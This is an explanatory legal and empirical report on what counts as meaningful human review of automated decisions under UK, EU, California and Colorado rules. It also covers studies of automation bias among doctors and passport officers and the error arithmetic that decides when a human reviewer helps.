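### The UK's statute and draft guidance

Under section 80 of Britain's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act does not define "meaningful", but anyone deciding whether involvement was meaningful must consider how far the decision depended on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. With Parliament's approval, a minister can make regulations specifying what does or does not count, and could use them to close a loophole or to declare a weak form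 of review sufficient.

The new provisions do not apply to decisions made before 5 February 2026, according to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. They replace a general ban with what the regulator calls "a right of challenge with safeguards", as quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance*. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity.

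The regulator's draft guidance of 31 March 2026 is more specific than the Act. According to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the reviewer should assess the decision while the outcome can still change, and should have the discretion and authority to alter it. The reviewer should understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks, and consider the data and factors behind the decision. These criteria apply to every decision about a person, so spot checks are not enough. The organisation must complete the review before it applies the decision, and should keep a record of the review.

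This is stricter than the standard of the Nuremberg appeal court, which thought it enough for a reviewer to pick out implausible results. The ICO also does not count designing the system or entering the data as review. By that standard, a Spanish police officer who only filled in the VioGén questionnaire would not have reviewed the score.

In a less demanding example from the ICO, a clocking-in system flags an employee for repeated lateness, and a human resources manager looks at the data and issues a warning. The ICO accepts this as meaningful involvement without requiring the manager to ask why the employee was late or whether the clock was right.

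A person affected by a solely automated decision can ask for human intervention afterwards. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) distinguishes this intervention from human involvement in the original decision. The later reviewer should have access to the original facts and must consider any new evidence. The organisation normally has one month to act on the request, plus two more if the case is complex.

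Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's new statutory duty to produce an AI code of practice* (2026) says the guidance will inform a statutory code, which courts will have to take into account in relevant cases. On 13 November 2026, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. For now, the draft shows how the regulator interprets the Act, but a judge could interpret it differently.

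The Act sets a weaker test for the intelligence services, under which a decision is "entirely automated" only if no human has an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it. A decision would fall outside that definition even if the officer who could object never looked at it. Since Parliament used different words for everyone else, a court has good reason to read "meaningful" as requiring more than an unused power to object.

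### The AI Act's two oversight articles

The AI Act divides responsibility between the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, which uses it. Article 14 (reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 14*) requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop it. The provider must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name.

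Making reviewers aware of automation bias may not reduce it much. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act, by focusing on providers, does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias, and that the awareness requirement will be hard to enforce. If a provider added a warning to the screen, a loan officer with a queue of files could read it, agree with it and still have no time to check the recommendation.

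Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them "the necessary support". The article does not define support, but it presumably includes enough time to do the review. Banks can meet the separate duty to monitor the system by following financial services rules on internal governance, but they must still assign suitable reviewers.

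Article 14 sets a more exact rule for remote biometric identification, such as identifying a stranger from camera footage. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. The two confirmations in Porcha Woodruff's case might not have met that standard. EU or national lawmakers can exempt the police from this rule where they consider two verifications disproportionate. Even then, Article 26 forbids police to base a decision with adverse legal effects solely on a match from recorded material.

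None of these oversight duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, the main date for high-risk systems, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force six days earlier (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026) and postponed them. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 26*, the deployer's duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, which include credit scoring and recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as toys and lifts. The provider's duties follow the same timetable.

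The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) states that technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late. It also softens a general training duty. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy, but now have to take measures to support its development.

### California and Colorado

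Businesses must comply with the automated decision rules in California's privacy regulations by 1 January 2027. The rules cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making, meaning that a business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret and use the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

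An earlier draft of the rules also covered software that substantially facilitated a human decision. The final version does not, so a business with a genuine reviewer for each decision is not subject to the rules. California's privacy act also exempts personal data covered by the federal financial privacy law, so the definition, though useful as a comparison, will often not apply to a bank's loan files.

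Colorado passed a broad AI Act in 2024, postponed it to 30 June 2026 and replaced it before that date. The new law, SB 26-189, binds developers and deployers from 1 January 2027. It covers software that materially influences important decisions, such as those about loans or jobs, so adding a human reviewer does not by itself exempt the software. After an adverse decision, the person affected can ask for human review, to the extent commercially reasonable.

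### The definitions compared

Colorado's right to review arises only after the decision, so the table covers the four texts that describe the reviewer's part in making it.

| | EU guidelines on Article 22 | UK Act and ICO draft | EU AI Act | California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | Controller | Controller | Provider and deployer | Business |
| Applies from | 25 May 2018 (GDPR) | 5 February 2026 (Act); guidance still a draft | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | 1 January 2027 |
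| Competence | Able to change the decision | Understands logic, outputs, limits and risks | "Necessary competence" | Can interpret and use the output |
| Authority | To change the decision | To alter the decision | To override the output | To make or change the decision |
| Information | All relevant data | Data and factors behind the decision | Means to interpret the output | Output and other relevant information |
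| Time | No minimum | No minimum, but before the decision applies | No minimum; "necessary support" | No minimum |
| Training | Not specified | Suitable training | Necessary training | Not specified |
| Records | Extent and stage of involvement | How the person was involved | Automatic logs, at least six months | None in the definition |

None of the four sets a minimum time for a review, although a reviewer needs time to use the competence, information and authority that they require. A fixed minimum would be hard to set because a simple application might take two minutes and a complicated one an hour.

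The duties also fall on organisations, not on the reviewer. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes what oversight staff should do under Article 14, such as remaining aware of automation bias and overriding outputs when necessary. If staff fail to do this, the legal question is whether the provider and deployer enabled them to do it.

### A loan officer with 120 files

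Suppose a loan officer clears 120 files in an eight-hour day, spending four minutes on each, and overrides 1% of the algorithm's recommendations, or about six in a five-day week. The bank sends nothing to an applicant until the officer has cleared the file.

She passes the ICO's timing test because she acts before the decision takes effect. She also handles every file, so the bank is not relying on spot checks. If the bank let her six overrides stand, she has some real authority to change the result, which all four texts require. She might still need a manager's permission for larger loans.

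The bank's schedule is harder to defend. It leaves no time for breaks in an eight-hour day, and a 20-minute call to a creditor would use up the time for five other files. Once Article 26 applies, the bank will struggle to argue that this schedule gives reviewers the necessary support, unless someone else calls the creditors.

A reviewer with 120 files and an eight-hour day has time to consider the relevant data if each file takes three minutes to read properly. If each takes ten, she can read only 48 properly. The other 72 would fail the ICO's test even if her work on the 48 was excellent, because the criteria apply to each decision. She would have the same difficulty under the European guidelines and California's definition.

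These figures don't show whether the reviewer is competent or trained, whether she can see why the system recommended a refusal, or whether the bank records her reasons. It would also matter whether her manager criticises her for overrides. In 2019 the ICO said reviewers should be confident that nobody will penalise them for overriding the system, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019).

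Applying the SCHUFA test requires another set of figures. Suppose 60 of her 600 weekly files have low scores and all six overrides are among them. She then departs from 10% of the recommended refusals, although she overrides only 1% of all recommendations. If all six overrides are instead among the high scorers, she refuses every applicant with a low score, and the bank looks much more like the lenders in OQ's case.

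### Why 1% proves so little

Two banks could report the same override rate even if one makes far more wrong decisions. Suppose each processes 10,000 files and its officers override 100 recommendations. At the first bank, the model is wrong in 100 cases. The officers correct 90 of these errors and wrongly override 10 sound recommendations, which leaves 20 wrong decisions. At the second bank, the model is wrong in 1,000 cases. The officers correct 60 of these errors and wrongly override 40 sound recommendations, which leaves 980 wrong decisions.

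The first bank has a good model and good reviewers, and the second has neither. To tell them apart, each bank could have experienced officers reassess 200 files in which nobody overrode the model, without seeing the model's recommendation. Officers who judged the files correctly would find about 19 errors on average at the second bank and probably none at the first.

In 2019, the ICO wanted organisations to flag reviewers who routinely agreed with the system and could not show that they had genuinely assessed its outputs. Those reviewers' decisions might then count as solely automated. Routine agreement was a reason to look for evidence of assessment, but was not enough on its own to classify a decision that way.

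A high override rate can also be a warning. In its draft, the ICO advises organisations to monitor reviews that people request after an automated decision, because frequent reversals may mean the system is performing badly. The loan officer's bank would learn more from the reasons for her six overrides than from their number.

### Adding a reviewer to avoid the rules

One objection to these definitions is that an organisation can hire someone to click "approve". At five seconds per file, one employee could sign 5,760 decisions in eight hours. If this passed as meaningful review, applicants could be worse off than under open automation, because they would lose the right to human intervention that comes with a solely automated decision.

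The European guidelines try to prevent nominal human review by checking for actual influence on the result, and the ICO's draft by requiring real review of every decision. In California, an employee who only clicks to approve the output would fail the requirement to analyse it and other relevant information. The AI Act instead treats a credit scoring system that profiles people as high-risk even if a person makes the final decision, so a nominal reviewer does not remove the bank's duties and may be evidence that it has breached them.

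The UK has also reduced the incentive to use a sham reviewer. An ordinary UK lender can now automate a refusal if it provides the required safeguards, so a sham reviewer would spare it only from giving explanations and handling appeals. In the EU, a sham reviewer could make a prohibited automated refusal appear to be allowed.

An organisation might instead argue that software only applied a rule that a person had already set. The ICO accepts this for simple rules, such as which payment cards a shop takes, but not for a lettings platform whose software evaluates people's rental history and behaviour before deciding who may rent. A bank that refuses everyone with a score below 600 is closer to the lettings platform because software evaluates each applicant, even though a manager chose the cutoff.

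Evidence is the weak point in all these tests. The ICO says organisations "should" keep a record of the reviewer's role, whereas it uses "must" for the timing of the review. An organisation that keeps no record may still lose in court, as Uber did in Amsterdam, but only if somebody brings a case.

Regulators have so far done little to test sham review, in which a person approves automated decisions without reading them. The Dutch authority fined Uber for deactivations it found to be fully automated, so the case did not involve such a reviewer. The fine is the second-largest under the GDPR, according to Sterling. The European Data Protection Board reports that Uber has stopped the violations.

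In Britain, the ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) found evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. Chambers and Partners' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* points out that employers without adequate safeguards can face fines. However, the ICO has mainly responded to its findings on recruitment with a report and draft guidance. The loan officer's bank cannot face a penalty under the AI Act's oversight duties before December 2027.

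## Whether reviewers catch errors, and what happens as models improve

Regulators define a meaningful reviewer as someone with the competence, information and authority to change the result. They assume such a person will notice when the model is wrong. Researchers test this assumption by giving reviewers cases with known answers and making some of the model's suggestions wrong.

### Doctors given wrong advice

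*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists believed an AI system had suggested a rating for each image, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

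| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists misrated more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that these figures do not apply directly to hospitals, because the AI was simulated. Users would also soon stop trusting a product that was wrong 30% of the time.

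According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a University of Nottingham team had 10 readers examine 60 mammography cases unaided, then again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool's marks on the images. In the 14 cases where the tool had missed the cancer, the median reader found 71% of the cancers unaided but only 39% with the tool. Eye tracking showed that readers also looked slightly less closely at these images when they had the tool.

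The readers coped better with false alarms. In 14 healthy cases that the tool had wrongly marked, they correctly cleared 39% with the tool and 21% without it. The team therefore advised manufacturers to reduce missed cancers first, since readers may dismiss false marks. Inexperienced readers may not, however. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, inexperienced readers called a brain scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 when the AI had raised a false alarm. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings under both conditions.

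Chatbots can mislead doctors in the same way. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan between June and August 2025, in which 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. Half the doctors received the suggestions unaltered, while for the other half the researchers had inserted errors into the suggestions for three of the cases. All 44 doctors had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically.

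Doctors given the unaltered suggestions scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given the flawed ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. Since half the cases contained an error, the loss on those cases was probably about twice as large. Using the chatbot was optional, but about 70% of the doctors in each group consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The course did not prevent the loss. It may have reduced it, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

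People may not notice when AI has misled them. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, a study of 185 medical students, 65 became more accurate after using AI and 26 became less accurate. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than the other students did. A reviewer's statement that the AI helped is therefore weak evidence in court.

### Trained staff choosing among similar faces

White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, tested a task much like that of the Detroit investigator who picked Porcha Woodruff from 73 candidates. Software searched more than a million Australian passport photographs and showed each participant the eight faces most similar to a new applicant's. Half of the lists included an older photograph of the applicant. Participants had to pick it out or answer that nobody matched.

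Students were right in 45.1% of the trials with adult faces and 39.0% of those with children's faces. A person who answered "no match" every time would have scored 50%.

The researchers then tested 24 passport officers who checked such lists as part of their job and had worked there for an average of eight years. The officers did no better than untrained people. Seven specialist examiners, who had more training and spent much of their working day comparing faces, did 20 percentage points better than both groups.

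The task was hard because the adults' photographs were almost ten years apart on average. Face recognition software has improved since 2015, but better software also returns closer lookalikes, so the reviewer's task has not necessarily become easier.

The result weakens one kind of evidence that organisations offer in court. Oliver's lawyers relied on the investigator's FBI training to show that he could choose correctly among the candidates. White and colleagues could not judge a passport officer's accuracy from years in the job, but they could measure it using a test with known answers. Practice alone teaches an officer little, because one who wrongly approves a fraudulent application may never find out.

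### Whether a person and a model together beat the model

A reviewer who misses many errors could still be useful by catching some. The meta-analysis *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than 300 results from over 100 experiments and compared people working with AI against whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. On average, the combination did worse by 0.23 standard deviations. It did better when people alone outperformed the AI, and worse when the AI alone outperformed people.

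Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. In *AutoAnalysis* (October 2026), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone analyzed only experiments with generative AI, which produces text or images. AI agents found the studies and extracted 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 results from experiments that also measured the AI alone, people with AI scored 0.35 standard deviations below the better of the person alone and the AI alone, which equals 3.5 points on a test whose scores have a standard deviation of 10 points.

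The two comparisons apply to different situations. A hospital whose doctors work unaided can expect to gain, on average, by giving them AI, but an insurer whose software already decides claims more accurately than its doctors would may lose accuracy by making a doctor approve each one. Most rules on human review require something closer to the insurer's arrangement. But the figures are averages over very different tasks, and in many of the experiments people wrote or designed something with AI rather than approving its decisions.

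Reviewers can lose accuracy by rejecting good advice as well as by accepting bad advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave some doctors a chatbot alongside their usual resources. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, among the 50 doctors in the trial, those with the chatbot scored 76% and those without it scored 74%. The chatbot alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. Medical Economics reports that about 75% of studies on the subject find that people distrust algorithmic advice and override it even after being told it is more accurate, and that the effect is strongest among highly trained experts. The experts who best resist wrong suggestions may therefore also reject correct ones most often.

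### Errors before and after review in 10,000 cases

Whether review reduces errors depends on how often reviewers accept wrong outputs and how often they override correct ones. The table applies invented rates to 10,000 cases and assumes that overriding a wrong output always corrects it.

| | Weaker model | Better model |
|---|---|---|
| Model's errors | 500 (5%) | 50 (0.5%) |
| Errors the reviewer catches | 300 (60%) | 15 (30%) |
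| Errors the reviewer misses | 200 | 35 |
| Correct outputs the reviewer wrongly overrides | 190 (2%) | about 100 (1%) |
| Errors after review | 390 | about 135 |

Review removes 110 errors from the weaker model's outputs but adds about 85 to the better model's, even though the reviewer is half as likely to override a correct output from the better model. The better model produces so many correct outputs that rejecting 1% of them adds more errors than the reviewer can correct.

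In general, review reduces errors only if

catch rate × error rate > wrong-override rate × (1 − error rate).

Each reviewer in the table is 30 times as likely to override a wrong output as a correct one, so each corrects as many errors as they introduce when the model is wrong about 3.2% of the time. With the better model, a reviewer who still caught 15 errors would have to wrongly override fewer than 15 of the 9,950 correct outputs (about 0.15%) to reduce the total number of errors.

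As models improve, the catch rate could fall for two reasons. The remaining errors may be ones that people also find difficult, and a reviewer who encounters one error in 200 files has less reason to search than one who encounters one in 20. The size of any fall will vary by job, and the 30% in the table is only an illustration.

The arithmetic also shows why a regulator should be careful about demanding more overrides. With the better model, the reviewer overrides about 1.1% of outputs, and only 13% of those overrides are right. Telling her to disagree more often would probably increase the errors, even though her low override rate may look like rubber-stamping.

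The organisation could instead send the reviewer only doubtful cases. Suppose the better model marks 500 of the 10,000 outputs as uncertain, and 40 of its 50 errors are among them. A reviewer with the same rates would catch 12 errors and wrongly override about 5 correct outputs, so errors would fall from 50 to about 43. This works only if the outputs the model marks as uncertain are the ones more likely to be wrong. Dividing the work may help more generally. In their 2026 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task, although the experiments differed in other ways.

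### Skill loss among colonoscopy doctors

Reviewers who rely on AI may lose the skill they need to catch its mistakes. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) describes a 2025 study of colonoscopy, in which doctors examine the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. Four Polish centres introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen, then used it for some examinations and not others. In the three months before the AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI.

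The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience cannot explain the fall. But the before and after groups were made up of different patients, and the researchers could adjust only for recorded differences. Zhou notes that the study did not report how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which could have had a significant effect.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after it was taken away. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. The seven inexperienced doctors went from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then to 36.3% afterwards. After adjustment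 for differences between patients, neither group's final rate differed significantly from its rate before AI.

The two results conflict less than they appear to. The Norwegian figures for experienced doctors make a loss as large as the main Polish estimate unlikely, but both studies are statistically compatible with a smaller one, such as a fall from 28% to 25%. The experienced Norwegian doctors also did no better while they had the AI, so they may never have relied on it. The effect may even be positive for beginners. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report that doctors trained with AI later did better on measures of quality, though they studied only six doctors.

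Skill loss could also lower the legal standard where courts judge doctors by what other doctors do. If the whole profession becomes worse at working without AI, a jury could treat a miss that would have been careless in 2020 as normal practice.

### The Hand formula

Negligence law provides a way to decide whether a check is worth making. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a barge broke loose in New York harbour and sank while its attendant was away. Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the resulting loss (L). Omitting the precaution is negligent if B is less than P × L. Few precautions prevent every accident, so the burden should be compared with the expected harm the precaution prevents. Courts seldom put figures into the formula, but it explains why a reasonable person takes some precautions and not others.

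Suppose that checking a file costs a bank $5 and a wrong decision costs an applicant $1,000. With the weaker model in the table, checking 10,000 files costs $50,000 and prevents 110 errors, worth $110,000, so the bank should check. With the better model, the same checks still cost $50,000 but add about 85 errors. A reviewer who accepted the better model's outputs without checking them could argue that a reasonable person would have done the same. This argument also supports the view of some lawyers that doctors may one day have to defer to a superior machine.

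The argument applies only to files that give no sign of trouble. Suppose the loan officer sees a note that the applicant disputes a debt, and half of such disputes are justified. A $5 phone call to the creditor would then prevent an expected loss of about $500, so failing to make it would be negligent no matter how accurate the model is on average. Under the formula, a reviewer who ignores a warning she has seen is usually negligent, even when she would not be negligent for failing to search every file.

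It also works badly when the worst errors are rare. Suppose a hospital's model makes 50 errors in 10,000 cases. Forty-nine lead to a repeat appointment costing $200, and one leads to a death legally valued at $5 million. The expected harm is about $500 per case. But after only 5,000 cases, the hospital would have a 61% chance of having seen no deaths. It might then estimate the harm at about $1 per case and wrongly conclude that almost no check was worth the money.

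A calculation that treats each file separately also leaves out the effect of repeated errors. A flaw in a model can affect far more files than one officer's bad habit, because the officer handles only some of the files. Suppose an update makes a lender's model misread the income of self-employed people, so that it may refuse 400 applicants who could repay. A reviewer who catches 30% of these errors and corrects them one by one still leaves 280 people without a loan. If she reports the pattern after the first few and the lender repairs the model, those early catches can lead to hundreds of correct decisions.

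Some reasons for human review have nothing to do with the number of errors. When a public authority is about to take a benefit away from someone, that person may have a right to be heard, even if it will not change the result. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, make a similar point about sentencing. Even if an algorithm predicted reoffending better than a judge, respect for the defendant's dignity and the need to justify the sentence might be reasons to keep the judge. The formula is also no defence to claims outside negligence, such as those under Article 22 or for breach of a promise of human review.

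### Blame without control

Some critics argue that human review often fails to make decisions safer and mainly changes who gets the blame. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green examined 41 policy documents and found two flaws. The evidence suggested that people could not do the checking the policies required. The policies also made flawed algorithms look safe to adopt and shifted responsibility from the agency leaders who chose the algorithms to the employees who used them.

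Green's example is an earlier wrongful arrest in Detroit after a false face match. The police chief blamed "sloppy investigative work" and said facial recognition had not failed. Yet he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detective could have investigated better, but he had not chosen the system or decided when to use it.

The best-known name for the problem comes from Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", as the ethnography organisation EPIC explains it, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology. Crootof and colleagues describe a related mistake by lawmakers, the "MABA-MABA trap", named after old lists of what "men are better at" and what "machines are better at". Lawmakers who fall into it add a person to supply the judgment an algorithm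 lacks, and expect to get the strengths of both. But the combination can have new weaknesses, such as automation bias or a confusing handover from machine to person.

The reviewer may also have no safe choice. Many US states require doctors to consult an algorithm that scores patients' risk of misusing opioids. Its maker says that doctors remain in charge, and they can formally override the score, but as Crootof and colleagues explain, a doctor who prescribes opioids to a high-scoring patient risks prosecution. Judges face similar but milder pressure not to release high-risk defendants.

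The court cases only partly fit the critics' description, because courts do not always blame the nearest person. In *Sampson*, the Alabama heart-screening case, the software company escaped the negligence claim because doctors were responsible for interpreting the results, much as Elish would predict. But Oliver won her case, the Spanish state paid for its officers' mistakes, and Uber lost because it could not show what its reviewers had done. A reviewer may also suffer without any lawsuit, for example by losing her job.

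The critics disagree about the remedy. Lobel (2024), in *Automation Rights*, questions the impulse to require a human by law when there is significant evidence that automation works well. *Humans Outside the Loop* proposes moving liability from the people who review outputs to those outside the process who made the choices behind it. Green would keep reviewers, but argues that a government agency should have to show that its staff can oversee an algorithm before adopting it. The agency would run experiments, first with ordinary people and then with its staff, and publish the results for democratic approval.

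US safety regulators already apply part of this approach. According to Crootof and colleagues, federal railway rules require designers of some train control systems to keep the operator actively involved for at least 30 minutes at a time and to give timely feedback about what the automation is doing. Companies must also record their assumptions about human performance so they can later compare them with experience. Under a similar rule, a bank that assumed its officers would catch 60% of errors would have to check whether they did. This is easier for railways because a crash is easy to recognize, while a lender may not learn for years that it refused a good applicant.

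### Remedies and how to test them

One of the more promising remedies is to have reviewers decide before they see the AI's output. Green's article cites two experiments in which people worked better with an algorithm when prompted to make a preliminary decision first. The preliminary decision would also show what the reviewer thinks without the AI, which a signature on a finished recommendation cannot. But a reviewer must then work through every case, so the organisation loses much of the time that the AI was supposed to save.

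The evidence on explanations seems contradictory. Green's article cites studies in which explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, concludes that explanations do not reliably reduce automation bias. But Vaccaro and colleagues found in a 2026 analysis that AI helped people more when it gave an explanation.

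Explanations can reduce the total number of errors while making reviewers worse at catching the model's mistakes. Suppose a model is wrong in 500 of 10,000 cases, and explanations lead reviewers to accept 98% of its correct outputs instead of 90%, and 60% of its wrong ones instead of 40%. Wrong overrides fall from 950 to 190, while missed errors rise from 200 to 300, so total errors fall from 1,150 to 490. An explanation that helps on average may therefore be a poor safeguard for people whose cases the model got wrong.

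An organisation can test its own reviewers as these experiments do, by planting known errors among the files. Suppose a bank plants 100 in a loan officer's queue over several months, and intercepts them before any applicant gets a wrong decision. If she catches 60, her true catch rate is probably between 50% and 70%. The bank also needs to know how often she rejects correct outputs, so experienced colleagues should reassess her overrides without knowing which were hers. With both rates and an estimate of the model's errors, the bank can work out whether her review does more good than harm.

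Planted errors have to resemble real ones, because an officer who learns to spot missing signatures may score well and still fail to notice that an applicant has paid a debt. Planting errors might also keep reviewers alert by making errors less rare, but the experiments described here did not test this in everyday work.

A company has a reason not to test voluntarily how many errors its reviewers catch. If it finds that they catch only 30% and changes nothing, a claimant who obtains the results can use them to show it knew of the risk, whereas a company that never tested can say it trusted its trained staff. Article 26 of the EU's AI Act does not require deployers to measure how many errors their reviewers catch. A legal duty to test would remove the advantage of not knowing. It would also help a reviewer whose employer gave her two minutes per file, because she could point to the results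 in her defence.
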